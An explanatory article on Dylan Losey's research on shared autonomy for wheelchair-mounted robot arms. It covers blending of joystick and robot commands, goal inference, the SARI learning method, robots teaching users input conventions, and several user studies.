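# Dylan Losey on shared autonomy and conventions across repeated human-robot interaction

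## Assistive robot arms and the problem of unlisted tasks

Dylan Losey works on robots that share physical tasks with people. He is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Virginia Tech, where he has worked since 2020, and a John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow, according to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow* (2026). He directs the university's Collaborative Robotics Lab (Collab), whose stated goal is intelligent robots that "understand — and are understood by — their human partners".

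Much of that work concerns the assistive robot arm, a motorised arm with a gripper that attaches to a power wheelchair. It lets people with little use of their own arms fetch a cup, open a door or eat without waiting for a caregiver. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) quote a participant with quadriplegia who said that "feeding isn't a little thing it's a huge thing". They also cite a World Health Organization figure of nearly 190 million people with some form of motor impairment.

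### Why steering the arm is tiring

Teleoperation means steering a robot by hand through a joystick or similar device. A joystick has too few directions to control all of an arm's movements at once. The JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm from the Canadian company Kinova, needs three numbers to position its hand, three to orient it and one for the gripper, but its joystick only tilts forward and back, tilts left and right, and twists. The user therefore presses buttons to switch between modes. The joystick moves the hand through space in one mode, turns the wrist in another and works the fingers in a third.

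Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a JACO at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on their caregivers. The researchers then had six able-bodied people use a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. These participants spent 17.4% of the time changing modes, while the arm stood still. Even after half an hour and more than 100 switches on average, they were not significantly quicker at switching.

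Small, fiddly objects are even harder to handle. A participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who had access to a Kinova arm with no autonomous features, estimated that it took about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The average feeding trial in the study, with a robot that planned and made the movements itself, took a minute and a half.

### How much help people want

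Shared autonomy combines a person's input with the robot's own action to move the robot, which places it between joystick control and full autonomy. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2025 survey preprint that Losey co-wrote with Hagenow, Selvaggio and others, traces "shared control" to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. The term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later.

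Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) write in *SARI* that, when surveyed, disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control, but neither of the two studies they cite quite shows this.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall let 17 people tune the assistance they got from a robot arm. Each participant tried the arm unassisted and at three preset levels of help, then asked an operator for "more" or "less" until satisfied. They rated the assistance useful (5.9 out of 7 on average). Some also gave up speed to keep control. In 7 of 34 tuning rounds, the participant chose a setting that was at least one standard error slower than the maximum level of help, which they had already tried. But only four of the 17 had spinal cord injuries, and in the second round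 the injured participants moved towards more help while the uninjured ones moved towards less.

The other is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, in which ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a robot's fork. They showed no clear preference for partial over low autonomy, and the differences between autonomy levels were not statistically significant. Even at the low setting, the robot made all the movements, and the user chose only how it skewered the fruit and how and when it brought the fruit to their mouth. Participants did not compare these settings with a joystick. Participants with more severe impairments gave higher scores on the questions about autonomy.

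So the evidence suggests that people like help, that some will give up time to keep control, and that the right amount of help differs from person to person, which falls short of a general preference for the middle. The right amount also seems to depend on the stakes. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study of household tasks, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control when the risk was high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies. They also reported that a robot they had programmed themselves would largely preserve their sense of agency, even though it acted autonomously.

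### Blending two commands

The usual way to combine person and robot is a weighted average. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, write it as

a = β·a_R + (1−β)·a_H

Here a_H is the person's command, meaning the joint velocities that correspond to the push on the joystick. The term a_R is the robot's own action, the joint velocities that its software has computed as helpful. The arm carries out the blend, a. The arbitration weight β is the robot's share of control and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person does everything, and at 1 the robot does. (The lab's 2022 paper on conventions gives the letter the opposite meaning, the person's share. Here β is always the robot's.)

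Under the formula, if β is 0.5 and the person pushes left exactly as hard as the robot pushes right, the two cancel and the arm stands still.

In many systems, β grows with the software's confidence that it has identified what the person wants. Gopinath and colleagues describe a typical rule. Below a first level of confidence, the person has full control. Above it, the robot's share of control rises linearly until confidence reaches a second level, then stays at a fixed maximum. Their confidence score adds a measure of how well the person's command agrees with the robot's to a measure of how close the hand is to the supposed target.

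### Guessing the goal from a list

All of this needs a guess about what the person is after. In the systems that Losey and his co-authors set out to improve, the designer gives the robot a fixed list of candidates in advance, and the software works out which is most probable with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, give the update as

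b_{t+1}(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b_t(θ)

The robot multiplies the current probability b_t(θ) that the person wants task θ by π_H, the probability that someone who wanted θ would make this joystick input with the arm in its present position s. It does this for every task on the list, then rescales the results to add up to one. The factor π_H is a model of the person, and someone has to choose it. The usual model assumes that people point the joystick straight at what they want.

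The robot's estimate of what the person wants can change quickly. Suppose its list holds a notepad and a tape measure, each with a probability of 50%, and the person's push is three times as likely if they want the notepad. One such push raises the notepad's probability to 75%, a second to 90%, and a third to just over 96%.

The problem starts with the rescaling. Because it makes the probabilities of the listed tasks add up to one, the calculation only compares those tasks with each other and cannot show that the person wants none of them. A poor match for the notepad still counts as strong evidence for the notepad if the tape measure matches even worse.

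### The drawer and the notepad

In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Jonnavittula and Losey show the effect of this on a real arm. The robot had a notepad and a tape measure on its list, but the user wanted to open a drawer.

The drawer was next to the notepad and both were in front of the robot, so the start of the reach for the drawer looked like a reach for the notepad. The software grew steadily more confident that the notepad was the goal. This did no harm at first, because the robot was driving the arm in roughly the right direction. When the two paths separated, the person steered for the drawer, but the robot kept driving towards the notepad without handing back control, and the conflicting commands left the arm stuck. The blending formula suggests why the person could not overrule the robot. Their command counts for only 1−β of the motion, and β had grown with the software's mistaken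 confidence in the notepad.

With the assistance switched off, the user opened the drawer. The help was worse than no help.

The two researchers included this single demonstration to explain why they left the list-based system out of later parts of their user study, and it doesn't show how often such deadlocks happen. But the fault follows from the arithmetic, and because the list doesn't change with use, a person who opens that drawer every morning meets the same resistance each time.

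Lengthening the list helps only to a degree. No designer can foresee everything that someone will reach for over years of use, and a longer list will include more objects that lie close together, where a slightly crooked push points at the wrong one. A location is also not enough for some tasks. The robot can treat reaching a cup as a goal, a place for the hand to arrive at, but opening a drawer is a skill that requires it to get the whole motion right.

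Instead of using a list of goals, other designs restrict the arm to motions that suit tasks it has already learned. Jonnavittula and colleagues count Losey's earlier work among these, and concede that such restrictions cause the same problem on a new task, since the robot overrides sensible inputs. They also credit two projects from 2021 with a partial solution. When the person's inputs match nothing on the list, the robot returns full control, the person demonstrates the new task, and the robot adds it to the list.

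Unlisted tasks are still a topic for future research. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 in two journals and one conference. Assistive robotics was the largest application, with 49 papers, just ahead of general manipulation with 46. One of their recommendations is "open world" shared autonomy, in which robots would learn goals and motions that nobody specified beforehand and would defer to the person when uncertain.

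Forty-one of the survey's 195 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study. Among studies with more than two, the median was 10 participants. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, which is a very short time to study a machine that someone will use every day for years. The survey leaves out several important venues, including the conference where Jonnavittula and Losey presented their 2021 paper, so these figures describe a large sample of the field rather than all of it.

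### Two gaps in knowledge

Alignment here means that the robot pursues what its user wants, which it must infer from the user's behaviour. The drawer is a small and fairly pure case of alignment failing, because nothing in the robot's design set it against the user. In their 2022 paper, Jonnavittula and Losey make this explicit by modelling shared autonomy as a cooperative game in which person and robot receive the same reward. If the person wants the notepad, both score −1 at every moment until the arm reaches it and 0 after that. The two players have no conflict of interest, but each lacks a different piece of information.

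The robot does not know the person's task, and in the drawer case it could not even represent it. SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) is the lab's attempt to solve this problem by learning how to assist from a person's past inputs.

The person does not know how the robot interprets their inputs. Suppose a marker lies right beside the notepad. Pushing the joystick straight at the notepad feels natural but gives the software little information, because someone who wanted the marker would push almost the same way. The robot could instead interpret "up" as the notepad and "down" as the marker. This would take no extra effort and would make the person's choice clear, but only if the person knew the mapping. Jonnavittula and Losey call such a mapping from tasks to inputs a convention, and in their 2022 method the robot reveals its convention through how it moves the arm.

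## How the robot learns a person's tasks from repetition

SARI relies on people repeating the same important tasks with an assistive arm. Jonnavittula and Losey introduced the method at a conference in 2021, and Jonnavittula and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2024, with proofs and two more user studies. Their running example is opening a fridge. The first few times, the robot has no information about the fridge, so the person steers the arm the whole way as it reaches for the door, grips it and pulls it open. After some weeks, the robot should recognise the start of the movement and do much of the rest. It can't just replay a recording, because the arm starts from a different place each time and no two reaches follow quite the same path.

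### From joystick recordings to assistance

During each session the robot records the arm's joint positions, s, and the person's command, a_H, at every moment. Three neural networks learn from these recordings.

The encoder turns everything recorded so far in the current session into an estimate of the task, z, which is a short list of numbers. Nobody labels the recordings by task. Ideally, the opening moments of two trips to the fridge produce similar values of z, and a reach for a cup produces different ones. The encoder replaces the step in which older systems compared the items on a fixed list.

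The policy takes z and the arm's current position and outputs the robot's own action, a_R. The researchers train it together with the encoder. They cut a past recording at some moment k, give the encoder the part before the cut, and have the policy predict the command that the person gave next. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

L = E[ ‖a_H^k − π_R(s^k, z)‖² ]

Here a_H^k is what the person did at moment k, π_R(s^k, z) is the policy's prediction, and E[ ] is an average over the plausible values of z produced by the encoder. Because the policy is trained to match this person's behaviour, the robot's help follows their habits, such as swinging the arm wide around the table on the way to the fridge.

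The encoder and policy always output an action, even when the person reaches for a cup that appears in no recording. The discriminator determines how much weight that action gets. It is trained to distinguish real recordings from fakes, which software generates by applying a small random force to a recorded path, changing its start, end and shape. In use, the discriminator scores the latest position and command, and this score sets the arbitration weight β, which rises when the input is familiar and falls towards 0 when it isn't. The score can be low for every task at once, unlike the probabilities in a list-based system, which are rescaled to sum to 1.

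Between sessions the robot adds the new recording to its collection and retrains all three networks, so a reach for the cup that got no help at first can become a familiar task later. This takes little storage or training time. Jonnavittula and colleagues report that a recording is 72 kB and that training took under ten minutes per model in one of their studies.

The encoder receives the person's commands but not the robot's, to avoid a feedback loop. If the robot wrongly inferred that the task was to reach the fridge, and its own commands counted as evidence, each movement towards the fridge would strengthen the mistake. Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that the robot therefore cannot infer a task from its own behaviour. That seems a little too strong. A weaker loop may remain, because the encoder also receives the arm's positions, which depend partly on the robot's commands.

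### How far off the arm can end up

Suppose the person has opened the fridge for weeks and now wants a nearby cup. Jonnavittula and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the arm moves along a line. In all past sessions the arm went to a goal g, and today the person wants a new goal g*. The researchers prove that the error is "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning that the expected distance between the arm and g* eventually drops below a fixed limit and stays there. They do this by showing that half the squared distance to g* shrinks on average whenever the arm is further away than the limit.

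The limit depends on how confident the robot is. Designers usually cap the robot's share of control at some β_max. If the robot wrongly takes the new task for the old one, β sits at this cap and the limit is

β_max·|g* − g|

In the model, the person and the robot each push towards their own goal with a strength proportional to the remaining distance. The person's push towards g* has weight 1−β and the robot's push towards g has weight β, so the two cancel at β·g + (1−β)·g*. With β at β_max = 0.6 and the goals 40 cm apart, the arm settles 24 cm from the cup and 16 cm from the fridge door, in the same deadlock as in the drawer example. Halving the cap to 0.3 would halve the error to 12 cm, but then the robot could never supply more than 30% of the blend, even on tasks it had learned well.

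If the robot's average share stays below the cap, the limit becomes

E[β]·σ_D²/(σ_D² + σ_H²)·|g* − g|

where σ_D measures how noisy the person's commands were in past sessions and σ_H how noisy they are today. The average share is itself a bell curve in the distance between the goals:

E[β] = exp(−(g* − g)² / (2(σ_D² + σ_H²))) / √(2π(σ_D² + σ_H²))

With both noise levels set to 1, the fraction in the limit is one half. For goals a distance of 1 apart, the robot's average share, E[β], is about 0.22 and the limit is about 0.11. The limit peaks at about 0.12 at a distance of √2. At a distance of 3 it falls to 0.04, because the person's commands look so unlike the old ones that the robot's average share is only 0.03. The hard case is therefore a new goal that is near the old one but not almost touching it. If the cup is on the far side of the kitchen, the robot backs off, and if it is almost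 touching the fridge door, driving to the door is nearly right anyway.

Jonnavittula and colleagues also conclude that noisy steering in the current session reduces the error, because it makes the input easier to tell apart from past sessions. Their formula supports this only when the goals are fairly close together. For example, with σ_D = 1 and the goals 3 apart, raising σ_H from 0 to 1 instead increases the limit from about 0.01 to 0.04.

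The proofs need strong assumptions. The policy must copy past behaviour perfectly, and the discriminator's score must equal the probability density of today's command under that behaviour. Because density depends on the unit of length, the same formula would make β a hundred times smaller in centimetres than in the metres the researchers use. The second limit is therefore a better guide to how error varies with distance than to its absolute size. The proofs also assume that the person always pushes towards the goal in proportion to the distance, with some random noise, but someone whose robot arm had stalled 24 cm from a cup would probably push harder.

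The researchers tested the limits with the actual networks and a simulated person. In one dimension, after 250 demonstrations, they ran 10,000 trials for each new goal. The measured error closely followed the limit for the less confident robot and stayed below the limit for the wrongly confident one. A real arm with a simulated operator showed the same pattern, though with only five runs per goal.

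### How many tasks fit

Other simulations tested whether SARI needs all its parts. Without a separate encoder, a robot that had seen three or five demonstrations per goal reached each goal less accurately. When the researchers replaced the discriminator with the policy's own estimate of its uncertainty, the robot handed back control in response to minor deviations, even on a glass-lifting task it had seen five times.

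The number of tasks the networks can hold matters more to someone who will use an arm for years. A simulated person taught the robot up to 20 goals, or places to reach, and the final error stayed roughly constant as the number grew.

SARI's performance fell as the number of kitchen skills rose to eight, although it still did better than a rival method that trained 20 policies and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Skills require more than a straight reach, and they overlap. The arm can pass through the same position on its way to push a bowl or stab a piece of fruit, and the person's commands at that point may not reveal which skill they want. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest separate models for separate contexts, such as cooking and dining. This would help, but something would then have to recognise the context, and eight skills is not many for a household, where even opening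 the fridge counts as one.

### What happened with real users

Ten people from the Virginia Tech community took part in the 2021 study. They first reached for a notepad and a tape measure, both of which the robot knew in advance. Compared with unassisted control, SARI and a list-based Bayesian system both reduced effort, roughly the share of the task the person spent steering. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, but with only ten participants, this does not show that they are equally good.

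The participants then taught the robot two new tasks, reaching a cup and opening a drawer. They did each task nine times, and the researchers retrained SARI after every three attempts. After six repetitions of the drawer task, the participants' effort was significantly lower than without assistance. When they returned to the cup, notepad and tape measure, a model trained on everything they had done helped about as well as one trained on that task alone. This study is the best evidence for SARI's central claim, because the robot learned the new tasks from the people it then assisted.

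The next study compared SARI with CASA (Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy), one of the two 2021 projects that hand back control when no listed task fits and then learn the new one. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes each task by a cost function, a formula that scores how bad a movement is for that task. CASA takes the person's path so far, adds the best possible finish, and compares the total cost with that of the best path from the start. If the person's path looks inefficient for every known task, CASA treats the task as new and works out a cost function that would explain the person's demonstrations.

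Ten new participants used a robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup from a can and stir with a spatula. The researchers capped β at 0.6. On tasks the robot had learned, people steered less with SARI than with CASA, and the robot worked against them less often. On new tasks, CASA's confidence stayed near its maximum and it slowed people down, while SARI's confidence was significantly lower. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI to both CASA and unassisted control.

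This lopsided result doesn't fit well with CASA's own evaluation. In a study of 11 people who steered a simulated arm from a keyboard, Zurek and colleagues found that CASA did return control on unknown tasks, so using it was almost the same as having no assistance. Several things could explain the difference. The lemon and the soup both travel to the centre of the pan, so the early parts of these tasks look alike. Losey's group also built its own version of CASA with a different learning method from the original, and the nine votes are for SARI over that version.

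The researchers note in a footnote that, to save time, they trained both systems on demonstrations by experts. Participants repeated tasks, but the robot did not learn from those repetitions. The study therefore tests how well SARI recognises tasks and hands back control, but not whether it can learn tasks from an ordinary user's imperfect steering.

The third study was a pilot with one disabled user who regularly operates robot arms. The user controlled the arm remotely with a web page and a wheelchair joystick while watching a live video feed. The session lasted an hour, including 15 minutes of practice, and produced six demonstrations across two tasks and three control methods. SARI's confidence stayed high, and it rarely opposed the user. The pilot is useful but limited evidence that the method works with a different interface and a user from the intended group.

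None of the studies ran for weeks, although the motivation is helping people with tasks they repeat for weeks, such as opening a fridge. Over that time people also get better on their own, a complication that short studies can largely avoid. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes repeated use at home of a robot controlled through muscle signals. Practice alone made unassisted control substantially more efficient. Shared autonomy made performance more consistent and saved the most time on tasks that involved moving between rooms, but manual control was just as fast on some close-up tasks. A long trial of SARI would have to separate the robot's learning from the user's.

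### Learning after every use

SARI retrains only after collecting several demonstrations. In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) object that users can wait a long time for better help as a result. They also argue that SARI and CASA focus on adding new tasks and neglect changes to a task the robot already knows, such as when someone puts a shelf above the cereal.

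ILSA (Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy) updates after every use. It starts with 50 simple simulated movements per task. When the person's command and the robot's planned action differ too much, the arm pauses briefly, and if the person persists, it follows their command. Before learning from the recording, ILSA replaces the robot's mistake and the person's recovery from it with a straight line from where the mistake began to where the correction ended. It then mixes the corrected recording with the original simulated data so that the update doesn't erase what the robot could already do.

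Twenty people with no experience of steering robots tried two tasks that involved obstacles missing from the initial training. Half used ILSA. Over four trials, their average time to pour cereal fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds, and their time to put a pill bottle in a drawer fell from 82.0 to 52.7. The other half used a version that never updated. By the fourth trial, the ILSA group was significantly faster, so practice alone does not explain its improvement. SARI's studies had no such comparison. But ILSA's designers specify the tasks and their stages beforehand, so the system can adapt to changes in a familiar task but would not help with the unlisted drawer.

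### Guessing tasks before the first repetition

SARI cannot help anyone open a fridge until someone has demonstrated it. To avoid this need for a demonstration, several systems since 2025 have used models trained on large amounts of text and images.

In *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a model that interprets images proposes likely tasks from the scene and picks the one that best fits the person's steering. The person confirms the guess, and the robot does the task by itself with a skill from a fixed library. Thirteen able-bodied participants completed 88.9% of tasks this way, compared with 76.4% by steering alone. *Assistron* (2026) combines joystick input with spoken instructions and uses an off-the-shelf model that turns images and language into robot movements.

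In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Losey's lab uses a particle filter, a standard method that keeps a set of weighted guesses and replaces them as evidence comes in. Each guess is a task, such as "open the fridge". A language model receives a description of the scene and repeatedly proposes tasks. The software groups equivalent proposals and stops asking for more once it estimates at least a 95% chance that the next one would repeat a task it already has. Tasks that the model proposed more often start with more weight.

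Joystick input then changes the weights. The software compares the direction the person pushes with the direction the robot would move for each candidate, and raises the weight of candidates whose directions match. If the person pushes away from every candidate, the robot gives no help, and the language model uses that rejection when making its next proposals. The robot still relies on a list of candidates, which caused the drawer deadlock, but the list now changes during the task and the robot can reject all of it.

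The robot must also learn how to perform the tasks it recognises, and for this the lab still relies on repetition. After the person completes a task, the software reduces their path to a few key positions and gives these to a language model, which writes or revises a short program for that skill. Someone opening an unfamiliar fridge might still have to steer the robot the whole way the first time.

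Twelve participants tested the lab's method on several tabletop scenes. In one, the robot started with no relevant skills, and people repeated the tasks three times. On the first run, they did all the steering. By the third, every attempt succeeded, compared with about 67% for a rival method that blends joystick input with a large pretrained robot model. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the lab's method overall. Its success rate and completion times were similar to those of plain joystick control, but people spent less time steering.

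The system also gives the robot much less control than SARI did. The robot's share is 0 until one candidate's weight passes 0.8, and then it is only 0.1, compared with up to 0.6 in SARI's second study. With goals 40 cm apart, SARI's formula for the error of a wrongly confident robot gives 4 cm at a cap of 0.1 and 24 cm at 0.6. The comparison is loose because the new system doesn't meet all the assumptions of the proof, but it suggests that keeping the robot's share small is enough to make it much safer.

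Fu and colleagues compared their system with Casper, which took longer and kept interrupting people with wrong guesses. Casper, like CASA, did well in its designers' study but worse in a competitor's. Fu and colleagues did not test SARI, so nobody has yet shown that the language model's guesses are better than those of a robot that has watched the same person for a while.

Related work tries to get more out of each demonstration. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, also from Losey's lab, store people's spoken or written corrections alongside programs that worked, so that the robot can build new skills from old ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptor*, question training a robot separately for each user, because the data needed multiply with every new task, operator and setting. They add random variation to a few demonstrations so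 that one model can handle many people's habits. SARI instead uses each user's repetitions to learn that user's way of opening the fridge. This makes sense for an arm mounted on one person's wheelchair, provided that the person keeps steering enough to teach it.

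## How the robot teaches a person its conventions

SARI adapts the robot to the person, who can keep steering however they like. In their 2022 paper, Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot keep its convention fixed and teach it to the person. The robot chooses from a fixed list of tasks, so it could not help with the drawer, which isn't on the list, but it could save someone effort whenever the notepad and the marker lie side by side.

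### One reward, many solutions

The method starts from a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of the alignment problem. The person and the robot share a reward that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it to the robot, even when this is less efficient.

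In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice as evidence of a strong preference would make 90 more, for a total value of about 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items to show the robot much more accurately how they value the two kinds.

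A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. Using the best pair assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the person learns the reward. If several pairs are equally good, the players also need a way to settle on the same one, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work in a footnote.

Conventions fill this gap. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) follows Lewis (1969) in defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided that everyone does the same. In Jonnavittula and Losey's system, the robot picks the convention, and a person who swaps its "up" and "down" will get the marker instead of the notepad.

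### Choosing a movement that teaches

At each moment the robot uses the person's inputs to find the likeliest task, θ*, by Bayes' rule. It then looks for a movement that would be a good signal for that task:

a_R = argmax_a π_H(a | s, θ*) / Σ_θ π_H(a | s, θ)

subject to V_θ*(s) − Q_θ*(s, a) ≤ ε

As before, π_H is the robot's model of how people use the joystick, and it encodes the convention. The robot treats each movement it could make as if the person had commanded it, and picks the one that would most raise its belief in θ*. A person who copies that movement with the joystick next time gives the robot a very clear input.

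The second line keeps the robot helpful. V is the total reward the robot would earn by doing the task as well as possible from here, and Q is the total if it makes movement a first and then does its best. The difference is the reward the robot gives up by making movement a, and the designer caps it at ε. If ε is 0, the robot only makes movements that are optimal for the task, so it cannot exaggerate. If ε is very large, the robot only teaches, whether or not its movements help with the task.

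The formula leaves out the probability the robot currently assigns to each task. With two tasks, this doesn't change which movement the formula selects. With three or more it can, because an alternative task that the robot has almost ruled out counts as much as a likely one.

An invented example shows why exaggerating helps. Suppose one target stays at +10° from the arm's position and another at −10°, and the robot considers them equally likely. The likelihood of a push is proportional to exp(5·cos δ), where δ is the angle between the push and the target. The person wants the target at +10°.

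| Direction of push | Belief after one push | Pushes needed for 90% belief | Progress towards the target, compared with a straight push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10° (straight at it) | 57% | 8 | 100% |
| +40° | 75% | 2 | 87% |
| +90° | 85% | 2 | 17% |

A straight push fits both targets almost equally well. A push at +40° fits the intended target less well than a straight push, but it fits the other target much worse, and only the relative fit matters. The most informative push is at +90°, but it hardly brings the arm any closer, so the robot needs a limit on how much progress it gives up to teach. In reality the angles would widen as the arm approached, so straight pushes would gradually become more informative.

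It seems safer to leave the robot taking people literally and help them exaggerate than to have it expect exaggeration from the start. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot paired with a person who is trying to teach it does better than a robot that expects teaching paired with a person who simply acts.

### Copying compared with trial and error

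People might also work out a convention on their own. To compare the two ways of learning, Jonnavittula and Losey use the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of someone who repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing which pays best. Here, each machine is one of N joystick directions. If the person picks the right direction, the robot finishes the task. Otherwise, the person has to keep correcting the arm.

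Let REG(k) be the number of wrong inputs up to interaction k. Existing results on bandits imply that for someone learning by trial and error,

E[REG(k)] ≥ Ω(log k)

which means that the expected number of mistakes keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of k. With demonstrations, the two researchers argue, it stays at a constant, C. They assume that the person initially has some chance of trying every input and that the person changes their inputs to match the robot's motion.

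The teaching depends almost entirely on the person copying the robot. Someone who ignores the robot's motion, or doesn't realise that it is a suggestion, has to learn by trial and error. The constant comes from Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), who analysed a robot that copies whichever option a person has chosen most often in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Jonnavittula and Losey apply it to a person copying a robot. But the result holds only if the copied choices are independent of each other and favour the best option over every alternative. The robot's demonstrations may not meet these conditions, because the robot demonstrates the input for the task it has guessed, and it bases that guess on the person's own inputs. If a beginner who wants the notepad points slightly to the wrong side of it, the robot could demonstrate the input for the marker instead.

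The constant upper bound that Chan and colleagues derive for the average number of wrong inputs can be large. With two directions to choose from, it is 2.5 if the robot demonstrates the right direction 90% of the time, 12 at 70%, and about 200 at 55%.

The argument also makes trial and error look slightly worse than it is, since the logarithmic growth depends on noisy feedback. If the robot responded to each of eight directions in the same way every time, a person with a good memory would make at most seven mistakes per task. Jonnavittula and Losey note that a convention may require a sequence of inputs in complex environments, and demonstration should have a much bigger advantage there. Five pushes, each in one of eight directions, give 32,768 possible sequences, which is too many for a person to try.

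### The study with 27 people

The researchers recruited 27 people from the Virginia Tech community and assigned each to one of three groups. In all three, the robot inferred the person's task and helped with it. One group got no teaching. Another got descriptions of the convention written by 15 online crowd workers, such as an instruction to point the joystick "left and down" for the notepad. For the third group, the robot demonstrated the convention through its motion.

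In the first part, participants reached for a soup can or a notepad. The robot's model was that people aim roughly at the target, so straight pushes worked but exaggerated ones worked faster. The allowed cost, ε, started at 0.04 and fell to 0 as the arm neared the goal. Participants tried three layouts, three times each, with the objects closer together in each new layout. In every layout, more people succeeded with demonstrations than with no teaching. Demonstrations also beat written instructions in the two layouts where the objects were closer. This makes sense because there is less to teach when the objects are far apart. In the invented example, if the targets were moved out to +45° and −45°, one straight push would raise the robot's belief to over 99%.

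To count as successful, a participant had to complete the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all users. Someone could therefore reach the soup can every time and still fail, and a strong performance by one group can lower the other groups' success rates. The measure shows who did better, but not how many people learned to use the robot well by any fixed standard.

The third part used a deliberately odd convention. Small left-and-right movements of the joystick meant "open the drawer", and larger ones meant "reach the soup can". Demonstration again did significantly better than no teaching or written instructions. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that such a convention is easier to demonstrate than to describe. This is plausible, but crowd workers wrote the descriptions used in the study, and an expert's instructions or a simple diagram might have done better.

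The second part tested whether people would apply what they had learned to a new layout, and they mostly didn't. The researchers moved the soup can and notepad, switched off the assistance, and measured how confident the robot would have been in the person's true goal before and after the first part. Confidence rose by only 2% to 4% across groups.

Jonnavittula and Losey point out that participants may have seen no need to exaggerate, because the robot did exactly what they commanded. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much anyone learned in the first part, when the robot moved the arm along an exaggerated path while people steered. Some of them may have been going along with the robot rather than remembering a rule. Participants may also have learned "push left for the soup can" instead of "aim away from the other object", and only the general rule would still work if the layout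 changed. Shih and colleagues expect partners to keep their conventions when a task changes, but in their model this holds for situations that look the same as before.

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to teach with shared control, tested on beginners in a racing simulator. The software compares how people drive with and without help to find the skill they are readiest to improve. It then makes them practise that skill themselves, for instance by leaving the throttle to the driver while doing most of the steering and braking. In a study of 50 people, this improved driving time and smoothness compared with independent practice. A robot arm could also withdraw its help from the part of a movement that the person needs to learn, though fetching a soup can is a very different task from racing.

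### The person who fought the robot

Eight of the nine people in the demonstration group adapted after one or two interactions. The ninth, confused by the robot's interventions, never adapted and instead pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel them and move directly to the goal.

The invented example suggests that this could do more harm than failing to learn, because a person who resists a correct demonstration can lead the robot to abandon a correct guess. Suppose the person and the robot have equal shares of control and push equally hard. The person wants the target at +10°, and the robot, having guessed correctly, moves towards +40° to demonstrate a clearer input. To keep the arm heading straight for the target, the person must push towards −20°. But the robot treats that push as evidence about the goal, and it favours the wrong target. If the robot had started out undecided, one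 such push would give the wrong target a probability of 64%.

Jonnavittula and Losey propose combining demonstrations with written instructions so that people know why the arm is moving strangely, but they did not test the combination. The proposal addresses the right problem, since this participant broke the regret argument's assumption about copying, and one person in nine is too many to ignore in a device for daily use.

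### Putting the robot's guess on a screen

A person can also help the robot more if they know what it currently believes. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), also from Losey's lab, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues had the robot display the probability of each possible goal as a percentage on a screen. While the 2022 method teaches people how to signal, this display shows them whether the robot has inferred their goal, so they know when to stop.

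The researchers first changed only the display, not the robot's software. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a simulated arm's movement, then chose either to guide it or to let it continue. They were more likely to let it continue when they could see the percentages. In person, 10 people steered a real arm to a green cube and used the joystick less when they had the display. The researchers ran the statistical test on 30 pairs of trials from those 10 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. They also conclude that people intervene more when the robot is wrong, but they report tests only for letting go and total input.

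If people behave differently when they can see the robot's beliefs, the robot should interpret them differently too. Hoegerman and colleagues start with a standard model in which people dislike both distance from their goal and effort. With the display on, they multiply the cost of effort by the robot's belief in the goal:

Q(s, a_H, θ) = dist(s + a_H, θ) − dist(s, θ) + b(θ)·‖a_H‖

Lower values of Q make an input more likely. The idea is that pushing is worth the effort only when the screen shows the wrong goal.

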